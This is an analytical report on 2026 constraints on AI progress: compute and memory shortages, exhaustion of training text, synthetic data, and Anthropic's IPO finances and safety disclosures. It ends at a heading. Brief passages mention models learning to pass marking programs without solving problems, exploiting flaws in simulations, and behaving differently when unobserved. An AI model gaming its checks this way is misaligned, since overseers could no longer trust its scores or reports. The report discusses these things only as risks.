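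Computing power was short enough in 2026 that labs turned customers away. In March OpenAI abruptly closed Sora, its video generator, to free computing power for its main services. The same month Anthropic began limiting access at busy times, and in April its service was down for around 30 minutes a day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) reports that programmers using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also hit their usage limits sooner than they expected. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it could not meet demand for its Astra model.

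Rental prices rose as well. A chip normally gets cheaper to rent as better ones come out, but the price of renting an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, rose about 30% between November 2025 and April 2026. Customers who could not get newer chips were renting older ones instead.

A lab that cannot get enough chips has to divide them among serving customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. Serving customers brings in money now. Capability research is expected to bring in more later, and a lab that neglects it may fall behind its rivals. Safety research, such as testing whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching, often needs the same chips but is harder to justify by revenue or competition. It also becomes more expensive as chip rental prices rise. At the late-November market rate of $6.53 an hour, an experiment that occupies 1,000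 H200s for 30 days uses $4.7 million worth of computing. Managers who wouldn't have questioned such an experiment when chips were plentiful may well ask for a smaller one.

The shortage could plausibly leave safety research with fewer chips, but the public record offers no direct evidence that this has happened. The cuts that labs announced affected customers, and companies have no obligation to announce that they have given a safety team fewer chips. Some safety work may also be spared because it needs little computing power, or because it helps to sell the product to businesses, which want models that follow instructions.

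There is better evidence that labs protected their largest projects. OpenAI gave up a video tool and later turned away subscribers, but it still trained Astra, a model so popular that the company could not serve everyone who wanted it. This is what we would expect if the company cut the least valuable uses of its chips first.

### Sold out until 2029, or counted twice?

On 28 October SK hynix announced that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, and that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. The company had just reported an operating margin of 80%. Micron could not say when supply would catch up with demand.

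"Sold out" slightly overstates the situation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) explains that SK hynix's claim combines signed contracts with orders still under discussion. The long-term contracts cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix considers the remaining orders very likely to go through because they reflect customers' actual purchasing plans.

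Altman has suggested that some of those plans overlap. At a Semafor event on 16 November, he said that many chipmakers were negotiating with their suppliers "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips" (Duprey, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, 2026). Earlier that month, he had reportedly made a similar point about memory to Samsung's managers (Dobler, *Altman warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage*, 2026). Altman explained that the industry had long had essentially one supplier of AI chips, so it could estimate how many chips were needed by asking labs like his what they expected to buy (格隆汇, *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求*, 2026). With several suppliers, the same purchase can appear in more than one plan. If Nvidia and AMD each expect to fill the same OpenAI data centre, both will order memory for it, and the memory makers will see twice the real demand.

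Altman would benefit from cheaper memory, so the warning may be partly a bargaining tactic, though that would be odd because he has spent years urging suppliers to build more. He also said that demand for computing should keep growing in the long run, and that he was worried about timing.

The shortage can be real even if some requests are counted twice. If requests are twice the supply and a third of them are duplicates, real demand still exceeds supply by a third. The shortage disappears only if at least half are duplicates. SK hynix also takes deposits on its long-term contracts, which makes it costly to order the same memory twice. Orders without contracts are the most likely to be cancelled.

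Fear of a glut can prolong a shortage. SK hynix is building the shells of new factories early, but it will open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, as 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. This protects the company if orders disappear, but it means supply will lag if orders hold up.

By late November there were signs that the chip shortage was easing. SpaceX, which rents out AI chips on a large scale, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, though neither company has confirmed this. The rental price of the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, according to an index of actual deals. SemiAnalysis also cut its forecast of spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028 and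 by about 40% for both 2029 and 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*. SemiAnalysis still expects spending in 2030 to be more than double the 2026 level.

It is too early to call this the end of the shortage. Rents for the B200 fell by about 9% in November but were still 48% higher than in late August. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices into line with what Anthropic and Google already paid. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising for the large clusters that labs use for training, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). Musk is not a neutral source, but if he is right, the shortage has eased least for frontier labs.

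### The cost in progress

So far the shortage seems mainly to have raised prices and rationed use. Memory was scarce during much of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, and progress might have been even faster with more chips.

The formula Tadepalli used, in which experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45, gives a rough estimate of how much faster software progress would be without the shortage. With the same researchers and 25% more compute for experiments, progress would be about 11% faster. With twice the compute, it would be about 37% faster, and a year's progress would take just under nine months. Doubling is a high estimate, because labs would use many of the extra chips to serve the customers they now turn away. The shortage may therefore have delayed software progress by a month or two a year, and perhaps three at most.

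A delay of that size would barely change a forecast of AGI in 2027. Forecasts of later dates could change more if memory stays scarce until 2030, because the losses would accumulate and labs would have fewer unimportant products left to cut.

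## The prediction that human-written text would run out

Language models learn mostly from human writing, and the supply of it grows far more slowly than labs' computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year. If larger models need more text, labs will eventually run out of new text to train them on. Researchers at Epoch AI have twice estimated when that will happen, and the first of their dates has already passed.

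### Two dates for the same event

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared the size of the largest training sets with the amount of text available. The largest language dataset then held about 2 trillion words, and datasets had been growing by more than 50% a year.

To estimate the supply of high-quality text, they looked at what developers put into well-regarded training sets. About half was web pages and social media, much of it filtered, and the rest was mostly books, scientific papers, news and code. They then estimated how much text existed in digitised books, papers and public code, and scaled that figure up on the assumption that these sources would make up 30–50% of a high-quality dataset. This gave about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing by 4–5% a year. Training sets would probably reach that size before 2026. Lower-quality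 text, such as ordinary social media posts, would run out between 2030 and 2050.

The 2024 revision started from all the text on the indexed web, about 500 trillion tokens, then adjusted that figure down for quality and up for repeated use. It estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The median date for using up this stock was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

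Epoch AI now summarises the 2022 forecast as exhaustion by 2024, and gives two reasons for moving the date to 2028. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than books and papers, which made the stock of good text five times larger. Experiments also showed that models can usefully be trained on the same text several times, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five. Together these changes multiplied the stock by 10 to 25. If the text needed for training doubles every year, the larger stock would last three to five years longer, which is consistent with the four-year change in the forecast.

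The 2022 forecast was roughly right about how fast datasets would grow. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or around 12 trillion words, which is more than the forecast's estimate of 9 trillion words for all good text. Training continued because the forecast had defined good text too narrowly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still gave a figure close to the old one, roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text.

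Public warnings could sound more alarming than the research. Fortune (2024) quoted Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, on "a serious bottleneck" that would keep labs from scaling up efficiently, but the revised paper concluded that labs would probably overcome it.

### How much text a training run needs

The Chinchilla rule can be rearranged to give the amount of text a run needs:

tokens = √(20/6 × training compute).

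A training run of 5e26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run, should therefore use about 41 trillion tokens to train a model with 2 trillion parameters. The 2e29 FLOP run should use about 820 trillion tokens. Because the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, 400 times as much compute needs only 20 times as much text.

Fourfold yearly growth in compute therefore doubles the need for text each year. The largest training run would need 300 trillion tokens by mid-2028, up from 41 trillion in mid-2025. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that text from closed social platforms and messaging apps could raise the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but that using all of it would postpone the shortage by only a year and a half. Using that text would also seriously violate users' privacy.

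The 820 trillion tokens are 2.7 times the effective stock of 300 trillion. A lab cannot make up the difference by training on all the text three times, because the effective stock already accounts for repetition.

Labs do not have to follow the rule. Many train a smaller model on more text than it recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, a run uses √5, or 2.2, times as much text for the same compute, and the stock runs out in 2027. A lab short of text can do the opposite and enlarge the model while keeping the text fixed. Epoch AI calculates that this can yield gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before they flatten out. Under the rule, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 3e28 FLOP, so a 2e29 run is only about seven times too large for its text. The 2e29 run would be less efficient than planned and its model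 would be expensive to run, but the model would still be better than one from the 3e28 run.

Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, may need more text. They pass each token through only some of their parameters, so training takes 6 FLOP per *active* parameter per token. If the right amount of text depends on the active parameters, the figures above still apply. If it depends on all the parameters, and a tenth of them are active, the same compute requires √10, or about 3.2, times as much text. The 5e26 run would then need 130 trillion tokens and the 2e29 run 2.6 quadrillion.

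### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how quickly repeated text loses its value (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). They compared two 8.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 178 billion tokens. One used only new text, and the other went through 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss, its error in predicting unseen text, was only 0.5% higher.

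They fitted a formula to their results. If a model reads U tokens once and then repeats them R times,

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))].

| Passes through the text | Equivalent passes through new text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 15.8 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

If repetition accounts for a factor of three in Epoch AI's estimate, there are 100 trillion tokens of distinct, good text. By this formula, about 11 passes over that text would be worth as much as the 820 trillion new tokens of the 2e29 run, but would take about a third more compute.

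The formula overestimates the benefit of many passes because it assumes that repetition never does harm. A model eventually overfits: it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that larger models reach this point sooner. On the same billion tokens, the best number of passes was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters but fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. The paper's fitted curve suggests about seven passes for a model with 41 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, which would need 11. This is only a rough guide, because that model would be 20,000 times larger than any in the experiment.

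Labs can also delay overfitting. Kim and colleagues studied how to train a model when text is limited but compute is not. They used only 200 million tokens, and ordinary methods overfitted, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model doing worse than a 600-million-parameter one. Results improved when they raised weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual strength, and when they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The researchers estimate that the ordinary method, which already included repeating the text, would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination.

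In a second test, on mathematical text, several models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens performed better, when averaged, than one model trained on the full 73 billion. Averaging many models takes more compute per answer, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

A fivefold saving would more than cover the shortfall in the 2e29 run. But the main experiment used about a millionth of the text in the stock, so the researchers had to extrapolate to larger amounts. Even a saving half as large would nearly close the gap, though it would require extra compute.

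Developers can also add material other than prose to the training data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code helped as much as doubling the text, even when they tested only tasks in ordinary language.

### Text written by models

OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Models can therefore produce enough synthetic text, but it is less clear how much another model can learn from it.

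One method is to have a model rephrase human text, which helps labs get more out of that text but does not replace it. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes a study of more than a thousand models in which the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, and rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that mixing in about 30% made training five to ten times faster. In another study, which used synthetic mathematics, the benefit levelled off at around 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of the effective stock of human text.

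A more serious worry is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that when each generation of models is trained only on the previous one's output, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Any finite sample of a model's output will leave out some rare words and facts. The next model can't learn them, so more is lost with each generation.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that model collapse happens because the experiments throw the original data away. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors grew with each generation. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell. The amount of data alone did not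 explain the difference, since models trained on equally large datasets of only synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the dataset in round i, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times its first-round level.

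GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories used as "original data", so the experiments were less realistic than that phrase suggests. In a similar test with pictures of faces, errors rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained on real data alone.

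Since labs can keep their old datasets, model collapse is unlikely to make their models worse. But to improve its models after running out of new text, a lab needs synthetic data that contains something the last model did not reliably get right. One way to get such data is to check the model's answers and keep the correct ones.

### Problems that a computer can mark

In mathematics and programming, a program can mark the model's answers and so provide the score for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported in January 2025 that this method alone had raised a model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71%. The model learned from its own attempts, without human-written solutions. Genewein and colleagues compare this kind of training to AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. They think that if progress comes mainly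 from scaling, labs may be able to generate data as fast as they add compute, so a shortage of data would slow progress but not stop it. They leave open whether this will work.

Labs still need suitable problems. If a model solves a problem every time, or never, all its attempts get the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. As models improve, labs therefore need harder problems. The answers must also be hard to fake, or the model will learn to pass the marking program's checks without solving the problem. A shortage of such problems was one reason GPT-5 was small.

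At known prices, such problems seem expensive but affordable. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on RL environments, simulated settings in which models practise tasks and receive scores. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade AI training material, said the same year that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. At $85 an hour, 100,000 tasks that each take an expert ten hours to prepare would cost $85 million. If each took a month of work, they would cost about $1.4 billion, around a seventh of what OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2025.

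Labs have paid nothing for most of the web text they use, and licences for the rest have been fairly cheap. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Books have cost more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 per book. Paying that rate for the whole stock of public text would cost trillions of dollars, assuming 100,000 words per book. A piracy settlement is a poor guide to normal licence fees, but labs would have much less text if they had to pay that rate for all of it.

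Paying people to write ordinary prose would also be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This would supply about a tenth of the text for the 2e29 run and cost roughly as much as the computer.

Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that if data became the bottleneck, labs would spend more on data than on compute. Known spending on data is far below that level. For pretraining text and for skills that a computer can grade, labs seem able to get the data they need by spending money and using extra compute.

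### Skills that are hard to mark

The evidence is much weaker for work without a clear right answer. Bengio and colleagues give creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses as examples, and warn that synthetic data in such fields could let errors build up from one generation of models to the next. A lab can train a second model to judge the first, but Bengio and colleagues consider this largely theoretical so far. Human experts can judge instead, but they cost much more per answer and often disagree.

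*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that labs are short of "external arbitration that text is true", meaning independent evidence from the world, such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. It also points out that real websites and business systems are unreliable, which makes long tasks hard to score. If each step works 90% of the time, a six-step task succeeds only 53% of the time even if the AI makes no mistakes. A 20-step task would succeed only 12% of the time, so its score would be a poor measure of the AI's performance. Retries would help, and the calculation assumes that failures are independent. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba and recommend commercial supply platforms like Alibaba's as a source of training signals, but their argument does not depend on that recommendation.

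Feedback on long tasks is also slow. If it takes six months to find out whether a business plan worked, even a lab that tests thousands of plans at once gets only two rounds of results a year. Simulations are faster, but a model may learn to exploit their flaws instead of learning the job.

How much a shortage of data would delay AGI depends on the milestone. The AI Futures Project's automated coder mostly needs skills that software tests can check, so a lack of data is unlikely to delay it much. A superhuman AI researcher must also judge which experiments are worth running, and it may take weeks of compute to find out whether it chose well. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including management, law and teaching, where good judgement is hard to score. If skill at mathematics and programming carries over to these jobs, labs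 may need little new data for them. Otherwise, labs will have to gather expert feedback one occupation at a time, which could take years even if they can easily afford it.

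## Anthropic's IPO filing: whether revenue and investors can pay for the growth

Power plants, chips and expert feedback all cost money, and the labs' plans assume that customers and investors will keep providing more. Outsiders had to piece together a frontier lab's finances from leaks and press reports until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that no other standalone developer of frontier AI had listed before, and that OpenAI had put off its own listing until 2027.

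Two days before its listing on 19 November, Anthropic still planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day 17% higher, even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. Investors were therefore still willing to put a very large sum into at least one lab in a nervous market.

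### Revenue, compute and the $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's 2026 results are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and the third-quarter compute figure in the table is an estimate. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion.

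| | First half 2025 | First half 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | About $9.8 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 200% | 55% | 58% |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $693 million | $567 million |
| Net loss | $13 billion | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

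From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill grew almost fourfold and its revenue grew 14-fold, so compute fell from twice revenue to 55% of it. The bill covers both training models and running them for customers, so the lower ratio shows that revenue now exceeds their combined cost, but not that training got cheaper.

The ratio then stopped falling. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole first half, and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter turned into a loss. According to Rijo, the company attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. If the short-term compute had cost 12% less, there would have been no operating loss. Much of the setback may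 therefore be due to the chip shortage, and would shrink as cheaper long-term capacity arrives.

Of the $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and from similar instruments. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion this way and the company's value then doubles. The right to take shares makes the notes worth about $2 billion, and accounting rules require the company to record the extra billion as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. If the investor takes the shares, the other shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of a more valuable business.

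Cash is a better measure of how much money Anthropic has used. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so over five years of building frontier models it had spent only about $9.4 billion more than it took in from other sources. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts cash flow for the first half at plus $3.9 billion and considers the company profitable. That is fair for the first half, but Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity, which other companies had to finance.

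### Payments due through 2045

By 10 November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that about half is due by the end of 2030, and that another $150–175 billion may follow under agreements that set no fixed amount. Lower totals circulated before the November filings, including $518 billion over a decade, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) traces to a Reuters report on an earlier draft. Reuters found that about 80% of that spending was either non-cancellable or owed even if Anthropic did not use the capacity.

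The payments due in the year to September 2027 come to $70.7 billion, more than three times what Anthropic spent on compute in the previous 12 months. The comparison is rough, because payments due in a year may not match the costs a company records for that year. To keep compute at about 56% of revenue, Anthropic would need roughly $126 billion in revenue that year, which would take growth of about 26% a quarter. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second.

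The payments due between then and the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. The contracts signed so far therefore allow roughly one more year of growth near the recent pace. After that, growth would be much slower unless Anthropic signs more contracts.

Anthropic's commitments would still cover much of the cost of the 2030 training run that Epoch AI forecast, which would use $200 billion of hardware. If the hardware lasts five years, it costs $40 billion a year before power and interest, or about a third of Anthropic's yearly commitments at that point. The company could afford such a run if customers didn't need that third of its capacity.

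Anthropic has to buy computing capacity years before it knows how many customers will want it, so it could commit to more than its revenue can cover. Dario Amodei said early in 2026 that if revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". For example, a company with revenue of $10 billion might expect $100 billion next year and order $56 billion of compute. If revenue grew only fivefold, to $50 billion, it would not cover the compute bill. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could lead to defaults on its financing agreements.

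### Suppliers that invest, lend and compete

Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion. All three companies also sell Anthropic's model, Claude, through their cloud services, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. They build or sell competing models too.

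Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a supplier in this position can see the company's prices and commercial terms. Such a supplier could also favour its own models when it sells to customers or allocates scarce chips. A supplier that is also an investor has a reason to hold back, because harming Anthropic would reduce the value of its stake. But this protection is weaker when the stake is small compared with the supplier's own AI business.

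Critics call such arrangements circular deals, since a cloud company's investment can come back to it as payment for computing. If two companies pass the same billion back and forth, both can appear to have more business than outside demand justifies. This criticism applies less to Anthropic's first half, when revenue exceeded the compute bill by $7.3 billion and customers' money could have paid the whole bill. It applies more to the commitments, which are far larger than present revenue.

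Anthropic can also borrow from its suppliers, drawing up to $77 billion in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share from Broadcom, a chipmaker, pays rent on chips, and that its interest accumulates instead of being due in cash. At 9% a year, such a debt doubles in about eight years. Google's further funding is conditional. Hindustan Times reports $20 billion tied to performance targets, while Rijo reports $30 billion tied to revenue targets.

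Other loans don't appear as Anthropic's debt. In these deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another, for $63 billion, on the day of the filing. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50 billion in December. Much of the leased capacity doesn't exist yet. If lenders lose confidence in AI, they may refuse to finance it, and Anthropic could run short of compute even if it has plenty of cash.

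### OpenAI, capital spending and the autumn sell-off

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so estimates of its finances come from the press and its executives' remarks. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (December 2025) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $20 billion, a figure from Altman, and its cloud commitments at $1.4 trillion. It also cites a company forecast of a $74 billion operating loss in 2028, about three quarters of that year's projected revenue. OpenAI would then spend about $1.75 for every dollar it earned, and investors or lenders would have to cover the difference.

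Such forecasts go out of date quickly. The same article repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic expected its first profit in 2028, but the company made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses grew in that quarter. If investors become cautious, OpenAI is probably more exposed than Anthropic.

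Large technology companies pay for most of the data centres that both labs use. Five of the largest buyers spent well over $200 billion on long-lived assets in 2024, and this capital expenditure has since tripled to more than $600 billion a year. Profits from advertising, shopping and software used to cover nearly all of it, but the companies increasingly borrow as well. In the week of Anthropic's filing, Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion.

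That borrowing helped set off a sharp fall in share prices in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that investors had begun to doubt whether data centres and chips would earn enough soon enough to justify the companies' valuations, and that rising interest rates made them more cautious. Within a week in October, some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. At the IPO price, the company was also worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares.

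*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor who thinks the market may be moving on from a phase of buying compute "at any cost". SemiAnalysis has cut its forecasts of chip spending, which fits his view, though it still expects growth.

### What would happen if growth stopped

People who expect an AI bubble to burst argue that revenue will fall short of the commitments, lenders and shareholders will pull out, and investment will shrink. Anthropic's revenue is vulnerable partly because its top five customers provide about a quarter of it. The company also estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other labs that train their models on Claude's answers.

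The share price also reflects expectations of much more growth. If investors eventually pay 25 times yearly profit, and Anthropic keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of $300 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion, more than four times the third-quarter rate.

But disappointed shareholders can only sell their shares to someone else, and the company keeps the money it raised. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together with the June balance, that makes roughly $210 billion. Suppose revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year and costs other than compute stay at about $23 billion. Anthropic would then lose $26 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $72 billion a year after that, and its cash would run out in the spring of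 2030. If revenue instead fell by half immediately, the cash would run out in early 2029.

The test leaves out interest and payments whose amounts aren't fixed, and it assumes that Anthropic signs no new contracts. It also leaves out a planned $26 billion sale of shares to business partners. Still, Amodei's warning about bankruptcy came before the IPO, and Anthropic now looks able to survive several years without growth. A crash would more likely stop it from signing new contracts than force it to switch off chips it already uses.

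Those who think revenue already pays for growth are therefore right about Anthropic in 2026, at least for the compute it uses today. There is less evidence that revenue pays for OpenAI's growth, or that it will pay for the data centres that lenders have yet to finance.

### How long spending could keep multiplying

Even a profitable company can't increase its spending fourfold every year for long, because the economy isn't big enough. American output is about $31 trillion a year. The time until a given kind of spending reaches some share of it is

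years = ln(target ÷ present spending) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

The table starts from mid-2026 and leaves out economic growth. Anthropic's compute bill was equivalent to about $39 billion a year in the third quarter, and it has recently grown 4.3-fold a year. The slower rate, 2.5-fold a year, is the ten-year trend in spending on computing hardware that Genewein and colleagues reported.

| Spending | Growth per year | Reaches 1% of US output ($310 billion) | Reaches 5% ($1.55 trillion) |
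|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute | 4.3x | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| Anthropic's compute | 2.5x | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Capital expenditure of the five large buyers | 1.7x | Already there | By early 2028 |

American businesses together invest about 14% of national output in buildings, equipment and software. It is hard to imagine one lab spending 5% of national output on compute, so growth at Anthropic's recent rate almost certainly has to end before 2029. That limit would come too late to affect a forecast of AGI in 2027, but forecasts for the 2030s should assume that spending will be growing much more slowly by then.

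How soon growth slows depends partly on how capable AI becomes. At the present ratio of compute to revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $550 billion to spend 1% of American output on compute, and $2.8 trillion to spend 5%. Those revenues are about 1.4% and 7% of the $40 trillion of economic value that the company's prospectus estimates knowledge workers worldwide produced in 2025. AI might earn that much if it could do most office work, but probably not if it mainly helped programmers. Rapid progress would therefore help pay for further progress, while a disappointing year or two could reduce funding for the models that were expected to justify the investment.

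### Competition and safety in the prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.

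These rules leave ordinary shareholders little power to demand faster releases, but they don't reduce what Anthropic owes its suppliers. Most of the payments fall due even if the company decides a new model is too dangerous to release. Google's conditional funding adds a direct reward for meeting targets on time. Revenue would continue during a pause in training, since customers could keep using the existing models, and chips freed from training could serve more customers. The larger danger is that customers would leave for a rival's newer model. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and thezvi thinks this was partly because its models were weaker than OpenAI's and because customers objected to how one model retained their data.

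Anthropic warns investors that its models may improve faster than it can put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI-assisted research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (KSAT, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). The company also warns that other developers may not adopt similar safeguards. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

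Warnings of this kind are weak evidence of what managers expect, because listing every conceivable risk helps protect a company if shareholders sue. On 2 November, Anthropic added a more specific sentence, which said that by its own estimates it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated, AI-driven progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Rijo explains that meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules.

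In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. But on the day of the listing, two months after calling for the whole industry to slow down, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and release of models for as long as safety required, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He set no threshold at which the company would stop training, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had kept the promise.

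## How much a slowdown in compute would delay AGI

Spending on compute cannot keep growing at its recent pace into the 2030s, and shortages of power or chips could slow its growth sooner. How much this would delay AGI depends on how closely AI's capabilities follow the compute used to develop them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simple model of that link and finds that a slowdown would delay one demanding milestone by seven years.

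They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than the person, so the horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI can run alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

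### From compute to capability

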